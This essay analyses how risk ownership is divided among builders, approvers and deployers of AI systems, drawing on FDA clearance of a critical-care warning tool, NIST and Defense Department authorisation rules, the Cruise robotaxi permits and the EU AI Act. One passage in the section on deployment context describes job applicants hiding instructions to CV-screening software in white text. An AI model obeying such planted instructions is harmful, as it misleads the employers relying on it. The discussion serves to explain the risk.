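# Who owns the risk when one body approves an AI system and another decides where it is used, and how evaluations should be scoped to that use

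## Background: approvals, evaluations and the parties to a deployment

Whoever owns the risk of an AI system has a duty to manage the harm it may cause and to answer for that harm when it happens. This duty is easy to assign when one organisation builds, checks and uses the system, but often several organisations share the work. A company develops a system, a regulator or a senior official approves it, and a hospital, an employer or a military unit chooses where to run it and on whom. The approver had some use in mind, but the organisation that runs the system may have another, or may plan the same use among quite different people.

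### The parties

Six roles recur in health care, defence, hiring and other fields where one body approves an AI system and another decides where it is used. The builder develops and supplies the system, and the deployer puts it to use under its own authority. The approver is the person or body that must give permission before the system can be sold, installed or used. The evaluator tests the system and reports the results. The last two roles are users, such as a nurse who reads a risk score, and affected people, such as the patient the score describes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in *Appendix A*, its list of the roles around an AI system, that affected people may never interact with the system themselves.

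In EU law, the builder is called the "provider". Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, a company also counts as a provider if it has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name, so a firm can be a builder without writing any code.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A hospital that writes its own warning tool is both builder and deployer, and the AI Act covers it even though it sells nothing, because the Act also applies to systems that a builder supplies for its own use. A hospital that buys a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own data) also moves towards the builder's role, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

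One company can even be the builder, the evaluator and, in effect, the approver. The AI Act places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment before sale to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as it stood before lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, the builder did this assessment without an outside body for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring. For biometric systems, however, a builder that has not fully applied the official technical standards must go to a notified body, an outside organisation with legal standing to assess and certify. The Commission can also require outside assessment for the other listed uses, after weighing how well self-assessment prevents harm.

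None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

### How an evaluation feeds an approval

An evaluation measures how well a system performed on particular data under particular conditions. An approval is a decision to permit something, and somebody has to judge whether the evaluation findings are good enough to support it. The two are easy to confuse because approvals so often cite evaluations.

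Clew Medical, an Israeli company, sells CLEWICU, software that estimates which adult patients in critical care are likely to become unstable. When the company retrained its models to run on 50 kinds of input data instead of the original 80, it had to show that they still worked. It replayed the records of past patients, 6,534 hospital stays from one American dataset and 5,069 from another, in chronological order, so that the models used only the data available at each point in a stay. The company kept the pass marks from its original application, including a requirement that the software catch about 60% of the cases of instability. It caught 63% in the first dataset and 69% in the second.

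Clew both built and evaluated the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviewed the application and cleared the new version (FDA, 2024). FDA had to decide a fairly narrow legal question, namely whether the new version was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, in this case Clew's own earlier version. A clearance of this type does not settle whether the tool saves lives in a given hospital.

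The same application widened the permitted use from intensive care only to all critical care areas, including emergency resuscitation areas and step-down units, where patients go when they no longer need intensive care. Hospitals had asked to run the software outside intensive care. Clew argued that the change would not affect safety or effectiveness because the software runs on a networked server that staff can reach from many parts of a hospital, clinical staff across critical care areas should have similar training and experience, and installation and training would be the same everywhere. These reasons don't address whether patients outside intensive care become unstable in the same way, and both test datasets contain intensive-care records. FDA may have seen more than the public summary contains, but the tests described there don't cover all the areas where the software may now be used.

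Approvers elsewhere can rely less on the builder. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* procedure, which the AI Act prescribes for some high-risk systems, the notified body may require the builder to supply further evidence or run further tests. If the builder's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself, which makes it an evaluator as well as an approver.

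Whoever tests an AI system, a good result means that it works for a particular purpose. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the builder describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The builder's description of the use therefore determines what performance means under the Act.

### Risk and what remains of it

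The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines the risk of harmful events in nearly the same way. Both probability and severity matter for a warning tool. Missing a dying patient is a severe harm, though perhaps a rare one. A false alarm does little harm by itself, but nurses who answer many of them may distrust the tool and respond slowly when it is right.

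Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Suppose the tool fails to flag a patient who is getting worse. In intensive care, a nurse is usually close by and monitors run continuously, so somebody will probably notice. On a general ward, staff may take a patient's vital signs only every few hours, and the miss can go unnoticed for that long. The same mistake therefore leaves a larger residual risk on the ward because of its staffing, which the builder does not control and may know nothing about.

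According to NIST, organisations that develop AI systems often lack information about how customers will use them, and deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer did not perceive. The two may also measure risk by different methods, and the developer may not disclose its methods. Even with full information, they could differ on how much residual risk is tolerable, since that depends on the organisation and the use. Formally deciding to tolerate that risk (risk acceptance) is a further step that someone has to take.

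### What an approval permits

Some approvals cover a specific version of a system for a specific use, while others cover the process a builder follows to design, test and update its systems. The EU's notified-body procedure requires both. The notified body examines the builder's quality management system, which is the set of procedures behind all its products, and separately examines the technical documentation of each AI system. It then audits the procedures periodically. The builder cannot put a system on the market with approval of its procedures alone.

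FDA used process approval differently in the Clew case, to spare the company a new application for each update. It cleared the software together with a plan for changing it. American hospitals keep different kinds of electronic records, and Clew expected to have to retrain its models for some of them. Under the plan, Clew may do so without returning to FDA if it follows the protocols FDA reviewed, meets the same minimum performance, and validates on patients from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half of the data. It may not use the plan to change what the tool is for. Clew therefore judges each retrained version against rules that FDA has agreed to, and FDA no longer looks at the results first.

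A second difference, which matters more for the division of risk, is that permission to sell a device is separate from permission to use it. FDA wrote to Clew, "You may, therefore, market the device." It addressed the duties in its letter to the company and did not decide whether any particular hospital should install the software. FDA noted that it does not evaluate information about contractual liability warranties, so a clearance does little to settle who pays when a hospital and a supplier disagree. Congress has also kept regulators out of treatment decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section of the federal law on devices, nothing in that law limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition.

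Permission to use a system is quite different. Before a US federal agency runs an information system, a senior official must authorise it. NIST's *authorization to operate* entry defines that decision as including explicit acceptance of the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The approver here belongs to the deploying agency and accepts the risk of the system in operation. FDA's letter to Clew contains nothing comparable.

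In England, a manufacturer of health IT must assess the clinical risks of its product under one national standard, and the organisation installing it must assess the risks of using it in its own setting under another. Shahidipour (2026), a clinical lead at NHS England, explains this division for health organisations in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. The manufacturer must also give the installing organisation its safety case, the document that lists the risks and the controls. The two standards cover only risks to patients and leave out standalone medical software that is not part of a health IT system. Both are under review, and a consultation on NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* and its companion standard for deployers closed on 11 September 2026.

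### One tool, two hospitals

In a simplified case, a company develops a tool that warns when hospital patients are deteriorating. It tests the tool on past records, most of them from intensive care, and the results meet the company's own targets. A regulator reviews the results and clears the tool for adults in hospital. Two hospitals then buy it, and Hospital A installs it in intensive care while Hospital B installs it on its general wards.

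| Party | What it decides | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company (builder, evaluator) | What the tool predicts, which data it learns from, what use the instructions describe | The tool, on past records, before sale |
| The regulator (approver) | Whether the tool may go on sale, and for which patients | Usually nothing itself; it reviews the company's results and can ask for more |
| Hospital A (deployer) | Whether to buy, to use the tool in intensive care, who receives the warnings | Whatever local checks it chooses or the law requires |
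| Hospital B (deployer) | Whether to buy, to use the tool on general wards, who receives the warnings | The same |
| Doctors and nurses (users) | What to do about each warning | Nothing formal |
| Patients (affected people) | Nothing about the tool | Nothing |

The clearance in the example is broad enough to cover both hospitals, so neither has broken a rule. Real clearances tend to be narrower. CLEWICU is for critical care. Another American tool, eCART, is for adult ward patients and is not cleared for intensive care, according to its maker AgileMD's registry entry, *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*. CLEWICU estimates the likelihood that a patient will need drugs to support the circulation, while eCART predicts death or transfer to intensive care, an outcome that makes little sense for a patient who is already there.

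Even within the terms, a deployer affects what the tool does. eCART calculates a score when staff record a patient's vital signs and ignores readings that no health professional has confirmed, so how often it scores a patient depends on how often ward staff record and confirm them. Each hospital also writes its own procedure for responding to a high score. EU law will attach duties to such choices. The European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, manage the input data and monitor how the system runs.

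Suppose the tool works well in Hospital A and badly in Hospital B. Deterioration is rarer on general wards, so a larger share of the warnings there are false, and the nurses have begun to discount them. One evening they disregard a correct warning, and the patient dies. Each party has a defence. The company met its targets, the regulator reviewed the evidence, the hospital bought a cleared product and used it on the intended patients, and the nurses had dealt with months of false alarms.

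Opinion on who should be responsible divides along the same line. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that operate algorithms, because those organisations make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects people. Other respondents pointed to the developers, who know things about the system that nobody else does and may be best placed to manage certain risks. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable, each according to its role. That is sensible, but the patient's family still would not know which of them had the duty to test how the tool behaves on a general ward, or who answers for harm that appears in only one of the two hospitals.

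## What it means to own a risk

In the two-hospital example, the company, the regulator, the hospital and the nurses could each say they own the risk and mean something different. The phrase covers at least five things, and one person or organisation rarely has them all.

### Five meanings of ownership

*Authority to decide* is the power to permit a use, refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw permission. FDA had this power over the sale of Clew's warning software, but it doesn't run the software in any hospital and never agreed to answer for what happens there.

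*Formal acceptance* is a recorded decision by a named person that the residual risk is tolerable. If that person changes jobs, the acceptance stays on file, but they can no longer do anything about the system.

*Practical control* is the ability to change what the system does or how people use it. A ward manager who decides how often staff record vital signs has some control over a warning tool that uses them, even though she did not sign off on the tool and has no dealings with the regulator.

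*Bearing the harm* means suffering the loss when things go wrong. The patient on the general ward bears it and usually has none of the other four.

*Legal liability* is a duty in law to pay compensation or a penalty. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's negligence even if no manager could have prevented it. Contracts can also change which company pays without changing which one can fix the software.

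### The authorizing official

US federal agencies try to give one person, the authorizing official, both the authority to decide and the job of formally accepting the risk. NIST's current *authorizing official* entry describes a senior federal official or executive who can authorise, meaning "assume responsibility for", the operation of a system at an acceptable level of risk. An older version counted only risk to the agency and individuals. The current one adds other organisations and the nation, so the same approval now makes the official responsible for risk to more people.

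The system owner, who manages the system, first assembles a package of evidence about it. The package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on whether the protections work, and a list of known faults with dates for fixing them. The official studies the package, questions the assessors and senior staff where necessary, and weighs the risk against the agency's risk tolerance and mission needs. The official then either authorises the system, usually with conditions and an end date, or refuses.

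Only the authorizing official can accept the risk, according to NIST (2021). A deputy may do all the preparatory work but cannot sign the approval. The system owner cannot sign it either, because of the conflict of interest. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity on it stops. The official can also withdraw permission when the risk rises too far or someone breaks its conditions. A change of official may prompt a fresh review, which makes sense if acceptance is one person's judgement.

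Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the official who signs the authorisation must review and understand the assessors' findings and accept the security and privacy risks of running the system. Faults that the official accepts as residual risk stay in the assessment reports but need no repair plan, so signing can end someone else's duty to fix them. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of NIST's rule on authorisation with its guidance, describes officials as responsible and accountable for these risks and requires them to be federal employees. A contractor may therefore test a system but may not accept its risk for the government.

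The risks NIST lists here cover security, privacy and the supply chain, but not whether a system's output is correct. That omission hardly matters for a payroll system, since anyone can check whether it pays people correctly. It matters more for an AI system, which can be secure and still give wrong answers that can be harder to detect.

### Who owns a wrong output?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) says that authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. The department authorises the system that hosts a model, and assesses the model but does not authorise it. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office and the system owners "will likely need" to set performance thresholds and decide how often to check them.

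Suppose a military unit uses a model to label vehicles in drone video, and the model labels a bus as a military truck. If an adversary tampered with the training data, the error is a security failure, and the official who approved the system had accepted whatever risk of tampering remained. If the training data contained too few buses, the same error is a performance failure, and someone else owns that risk.

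It isn't obvious who owns the risk. The test team must check that performance stays within accepted limits, and the guide refers to the department's ethical principles on human responsibility for the use of AI. But if the agreed threshold was 95% accuracy, the model reached 96%, and the bus was among the 4% it got wrong, then everybody followed the guide. Whoever decided that 95% was enough for this mission effectively accepted the risk of such errors, even if they signed nothing or didn't think of it that way.

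But elsewhere the guide has the authorizing official assess and authorise "mission risk" for as long as the authorisation lasts, and a mislabelled bus is surely a mission risk. The two passages are consistent if the official is not to blame for an inaccurate model but is responsible for letting it run where accuracy matters, provided the performance figures were in the package. The department would do better to state this explicitly and to name the person who accepts the errors that a model will still make after it passes evaluation.

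The guide is based on NIST's risk framework. In September 2025, the Department of Defense replaced that framework with a faster process built on automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The department's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* still contains an "Authorize" step, so the question of what the signature covers remains.

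### Does the signer own the risk?

One rule would settle all of this: whoever signs owns the risk. It gives everyone a name before anything goes wrong, and it gives the signer a strong reason to read the package. As an argument about who should answer for harm, though, it needs some premises:

1. The signer knows enough about the system and its use to judge the risk.
2. The signer can refuse.
3. The signer can change the conditions under which the system runs.
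4. Someone who knowingly permits a risk, and could have refused or reduced it, should answer for the result.

I would not quarrel much with the last one.

 The other three are claims about how approvals work in practice, and the evidence on them is mixed.

The official knows the system mostly second-hand. The system owner assembles the package, assessors write the reports, and outside suppliers hold many of the details. NIST tells agencies to make sure that suppliers provide what the official needs. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study of military approvals for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that this is enough. She writes that assessors rarely combine expertise in the newest commercial software with knowledge of the threats to it, the mission and the approval process. She calls the result "compliance theater". Her sources are government documents, testimony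 and practitioners' accounts, and she could find no reliable figures even on how long approvals take. They are good evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is. In a draft reproduced in OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix D*, NIST acknowledged that officials with a narrow view sometimes decided without fully understanding the risks or explicitly accepting them.

The power to refuse is much more secure, at least on paper. Refusing also has few consequences for the official, who answers for data breaches but, as Carroll notes, not for delay. However, one official's refusal may not stop the system. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with differing requirements, and no central directory lists them. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programmes look for an official who has time for them and seems to demand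 less.

Withholding approval can also harm people. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that they believed civilians had died because fixes to software were ready but still awaiting approval. Nobody signs for that risk, so a rule that assigns ownership to whoever signs will tend to miss the harm that comes from not signing.

The premise about changing the conditions is the weakest. Officials can impose limits on a system, and NIST expects them to verify compliance through monitoring, but other people have to implement the limits. When a programme builds on one of the military's shared computing platforms, the platform's operators may supply more than 80% of the required security controls. Under NIST's guidance, authorizing officials either oversee a system's budget or take responsibility for the mission it supports, but Carroll finds that they have no budgetary responsibility and that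 approval is their main means of influence. An official in that position can make approval conditional but cannot fund the work needed to meet the conditions.

The signer fairly owns the decision to permit this system, on this evidence, under these conditions, until this date. But only someone who controls the part that failed can own what happens afterwards.

### Many hands and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, and for excusing them only if they were compelled to act or were ignorant through no fault of their own. The rule "whoever signs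 owns the risk" is close to blaming whoever is at the top, which Thompson rejected.

Military approvals show how the problem can arise without anyone behaving badly. Carroll describes a process in which no stage belongs to a single actor. Programme managers blame delays on the officials' reviews, officials blame incomplete paperwork from contractors, and contractors blame changing requirements. Carroll is writing about delay, but a wrong output would involve many of the same people.

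Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators' mistakes even though the systems' design had helped cause those mistakes.

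The nurse who disregarded a correct warning after months of false alarms is an obvious candidate for blame, because her decision was the last one before the patient died and is the easiest to find in the records. The people who chose the alarm threshold and installed the tool on that ward made their decisions months earlier. Elish wrote about operators, but an authorizing official who signs without the knowledge or the means to change anything could end up in much the same position.

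### Two permits for one robotaxi

California divides approval of driverless taxis between two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and run driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services that use those cars.

 Cruise, a robotaxi company under General Motors, needed both permits.

The California Public Utilities Commission's first permit for Cruise to charge for driverless rides covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., except in bad weather, according to the commission's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*. On 10 August 2023 the commission extended paid service to the whole city at all hours.

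In its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission claimed a broad mandate to promote safety, including public safety, but applied a narrower test. Cruise had to hold a valid DMV permit and submit a complete plan that reasonably protected passengers, covering matters such as finding the right car, reaching the company during a ride and dealing with hostile people.

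San Francisco objected and asked for tests of readiness and growth in stages. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of December 2022, most involving Cruise, and the city described cars obstructing a fire engine and running over a fire hose. Cruise replied that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical performance and that the city could enforce its own traffic rules. The commission's staff set the objections aside because, in their view, the city was reopening settled policy. Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) reported that the commission had refused to require local approval, so the city had no permit of its own to withhold. Each body could therefore treat a robotaxi blocking a fire engine as another body's responsibility.

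On 2 October 2023, at about 9:30 p.m., an unidentified driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The August approval let Cruise charge for rides at that hour, which its old permit did not, but Cruise could already carry passengers for free at any time, so the approval may have made no difference.

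Both approvers then depended on Cruise for the facts. The video that Cruise showed the DMV the next day ended at the first stop, according to California DMV (2023), and the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its telephone account to the commission, which received the full video on 19 October.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation of safety information, and describes the department's rules as a framework for safe testing and deployment on public roads. The suspension also automatically halted Cruise's driverless taxi service, because the California Public Utilities Commission's permission for the service depended on the DMV's. In December, the commission's *Joint Assigned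 Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) referred to the agency's own "duty to understand and ensure the safety" of the passenger service, and reserved the right to suspend Cruise even if the DMV lifted its suspension.

The agencies' own descriptions therefore overlap, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) also observed. The DMV was responsible for how the cars drove, and the commission was responsible for a taxi service whose safety depended largely on that driving. Linking the permits worked well for halting operations, since one agency's decision stopped both activities. It did much less to ensure that the agencies had the same information.

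The five kinds of ownership were split among several parties. The agencies had the authority, Cruise had practical control, and the pedestrian bore the harm. Cruise also paid the commission the maximum penalty of $112,500, for withholding information rather than for the driving. Claims Journal (2024) breaks this down as $7,500 for each of 15 days. ABC7 News reported that Cruise reached a separate settlement with the pedestrian. Formal acceptance is the hardest to assign. A complete passenger plan and the absence of "unreasonable risk" are standards for granting and suspending permits, and neither requires a named official to accept the remaining risk to people in the street.

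### Banks and civil agencies

Banks have long separated the people who build a model from those who use it and those who check it. US guidance from 2011 also gave banks a model owner, usually in the business unit that relied on the model, who was ultimately accountable for its use and performance. The Defense Department's guide lacks this role.

In April 2026, regulators replaced the 2011 text and older guidance on credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the division of work, but its section on roles does not name a model owner. Under the guidance, banks should make clear which individuals are responsible for each key activity.

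| Role | What the 2026 guidance expects |
|---|---|
| Developer | Starts from a clear statement of purpose, and tests whether the model performs as intended |
| User | Understands the model's limits, gives feedback, and considers further analysis before extending it to a new purpose |
| Validator | Checks whether the model performs as expected, usually before first use, and identifies its limits |

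Validators are supposed to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. Carroll finds expertise in short supply among the people who assess military systems. A bank that buys a model must still understand and monitor it, even if the supplier withholds the code. Someone is therefore responsible for the model's performance at each step, but each bank now has to decide who accepts the remaining errors.

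The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act on their own over several steps), on which the regulators plan to request information, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks therefore have the least guidance about who should own what for the newest systems.

US civil agencies have a different arrangement, based on permission to omit a safeguard. A White House budget office memo of April 2025, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, which IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them and maintain human oversight. They have 365 days from the memo to document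 compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of these requirements. Agencies must publish the waivers, track them centrally and report them to the budget office, according to the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Without a waiver, an agency must stop using AI that does not comply.

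A waiver raises the residual risk, so the officer who grants one is accepting risk, even if nobody calls it that. That officer need not run the system or bear any of the harm. NIST bars system owners from authorising their own systems because of the conflict of interest, but the White House has recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", as MeriTalk reported. The official who can waive a safeguard therefore also has the job of promoting AI. Publishing waivers is the main check on that conflict, but it helps only if somebody outside the agency reads them and can tell from them what risk the officer accepted.

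## What a deployment context is and who sets it

An AI system's deployment context consists of whom it serves, what it may do without asking permission, and who monitors it. An official who signs an authorisation or waives a safeguard has some use of the system in mind, and how much risk the official accepts depends on these facts. The official seldom controls all of them, and the system's builder may never learn some of them.

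### The parts of a context

A deployment context consists of a system's purpose, its users, the people it affects, its inputs, permissions, human oversight, scale and likely adversaries. The two hospitals in the opening example bought the same warning tool, but its risk would change if any one of these parts changed.

| Part | Intensive care in Hospital A | A change that alters the risk |
|---|---|---|
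| Purpose | Call staff to a patient sooner | Doctors use low scores to decide who can go home |
| Users | Intensive-care nurses | Agency staff who have never seen a score |
| Affected people | Patients who often deteriorate | Patients who rarely do |
| Inputs | Continuous readings from monitors | Readings that staff take every few hours |
| Permissions | Display a score | Page the emergency team automatically |
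| Human oversight | A nurse within sight of the bed | One nurse for a dozen patients |
| Scale | One unit | Every ward in a hospital group |
| Likely adversaries | Nobody with much to gain | Staff who delay entering readings because a high score brings extra work |

The affected people are part of the deployment context, and a tool with the same error rates can give a much higher share of false warnings in one group of patients than in another. Suppose the tool catches 65 of every 100 patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 who do not. (The first figure is close to what Clew's software achieved, and the second is invented.) If 20% of intensive-care patients deteriorate, the tool gives 130 correct warnings and 40 false ones per 1,000 patients, so a nurse who answers a warning will usually find a patient in trouble. If only 2% of ward patients deteriorate, it gives 13 correct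 warnings and 49 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about four warnings in five are false.

One change can also cause another. Once the nurses discount the warnings, the move to the wards has weakened human oversight as well, even if the hospital doesn't change the staffing.

Adversaries matter much more in hiring than in a hospital. A job applicant gains from fooling a screening tool and can try to do so by hiding instructions to the software in white text on a CV. A company that tested the tool on CVs written before applicants knew about such software would not learn how it handles these attempts.

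### Intended purpose, misuse and actual use

The builder's statement of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and is usually written before anyone has bought the system. The statement is partly a forecast and partly a commitment, and the actual deployment context can be different from the first day.

Some of those differences count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The misuse need not be in bad faith. For example, if the instructions tell staff to keep up their normal observations, a tired nurse who skips a round because the score is low is misusing the tool, and a builder familiar with night shifts on a ward could have predicted it.

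Actual use is what people do with the system day to day. It can stay the same while the context changes. For example, the nurses in Hospital B may follow the procedure exactly for years while the hospital starts to admit older and sicker patients.

Makers of self-driving cars use a narrower concept, the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a driving system is designed to work. Cruise's first permit for paid rides set similar limits on streets, speed, hours and weather. It also capped the fleet at 30 cars, which is part of the deployment context but not of the operational design domain. Each car drives the same way in a fleet of 30 or 300, but the larger fleet is more likely to encounter a fire engine. San Francisco's complaints were largely about fleet size.

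An operational design domain is also easier to enforce, because the company can program the car to reject trips outside it. A warning tool can't be programmed to switch off on a ward with too few nurses on duty unless it has access to the rota. But a car can still do harm within its domain. Cruise's robotaxi dragged the pedestrian on a city street at night, where and when the company had designed it to drive.

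### Who sets the context

Four parties shape the context, mostly one after another. The builder declares a use. The approver limits it, as FDA did when it cleared Clew's software for critical care but not hospital-wide. The deployer then chooses the place, the staff, the permissions and the number of patients. Finally, the users gradually change how they use the tool. A charge nurse in Hospital B might start sorting the list of scores at each shift change to decide who gets the beds near the nurses' station. That may well be a good idea, but nobody approved the tool for allocating beds.

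Which organisation counts as the deployer can be unclear when a supplier runs the software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes the test in the Commission's November 2026 guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how people use it, even without technical control. A company that hires an advertising agency is not a deployer if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, but it probably is one if it picks the tools or directs their use. By that test, Hospital B remains the deployer even if the supplier hosts the tool and sets its alarm threshold.

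Doctors have long used medical products for purposes other than the declared ones. In the United States, the FDA approves a drug together with its label, which lists the conditions the drug is for, and the manufacturer may not promote it for others. Doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label prescribing, and the law gives them the same freedom with medical devices. The regulator therefore controls what the seller claims and mostly leaves the use to the doctor, who is accountable for it through professional discipline and malpractice suits.

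There is a good reason for this, since some patients have conditions that no manufacturer has paid to study, and some off-label treatments are standard care. But David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of the prescriptions American office doctors wrote for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

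The arrangement for off-label prescribing transfers badly to AI systems. A licensed prescriber decides for one patient, who can ask questions and refuse. When Hospital B installs a tool on its wards, one purchasing decision covers thousands of patients who will probably never hear of it. An employer that uses office software to assess job applicants has no professional licence that could be revoked.

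### How the EU AI Act assigns the context

Like drug law, the AI Act starts from the seller's description of the product's intended use. It also has a rule for customers who depart from that description, which drug law lacks.

1. The builder declares the intended purpose.
2. The builder compares that purpose with the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes European Commission's *AI Act* page example of CV-sorting software for recruitment, or with the EU safety laws that cover certain products. It makes no difference at this step whether a person takes the final decision.
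3. For a use on the list, the builder may claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work.
4. If the system is still high-risk, the builder must meet the Act's requirements before selling it, even if nobody has used it yet.
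5. If a customer changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25(1)(c) makes the customer its provider. The customer then owes what the builder of a high-risk system owes, including the conformity assessment.

A customer also becomes the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one.

The builder's description of a system matters a lot in this scheme. The European Commission explains in a footnote to its draft guidance that a tool for scoring contract bids does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory score a self-employed person, provided that in practice it does not select or exclude the person instead of the bid. Yet the exemptions depend on whether the system materially influences a decision about somebody, and that influence occurs when the customer uses it. In *EU Commission draft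 guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper expects the answer to depend on how people use such tools in practice, but the builder has to answer before anyone has used the tool.

The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated since publication. The new dates will not move if the standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

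Systems already on the market or in service when the duties start to apply to them are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A private employer that builds its own tool for ranking applicants and starts using it in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. Its applicants would face the same risk as those of an employer that started in January 2028 and had to comply.

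### When a builder excludes a use

Builders of chat systems describe their products as good for almost anything, which makes the first step hard to apply. The European Commission addressed this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

Under paragraph 12, a builder that presents its system as broadly applicable, and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, in effect includes them. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the builder's examples or marketing promote it. For instance, a company could not ban hiring decisions in its terms and also publish a video of a recruiter shortlisting candidates with its product. The European Commission wants any limits to be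 clear, concrete and coherent across all the builder's materials.

Paragraph 12 makes the Act's clear distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse less clear. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but under paragraph 12 a foreseeable use becomes part of the intended purpose if the builder fails to exclude it. An HR officer who ranks CVs with a chat system might therefore be misusing it or using it as intended, depending on what the builder's sales team has published.

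DLA Piper reads the paragraph as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless their builders take clear steps to exclude those purposes, and warns that this standard may be hard to meet. The firm also argues that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by picking the task. This conflicts with the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. The firm is still right that a customer who directs such a system to a high-risk task may take on the provider's duties, as long as the system was not already high-risk.

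That condition matters more than it seems to. Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. If careless marketing has made a chat system high-risk, a customer who ranks applicants with it has not changed its purpose, and would be an ordinary deployer with lighter duties. The builder would owe the conformity assessment for a use it may have believed it had banned. (A customer that builds a separate product on top of the system may still be the provider of that product.)

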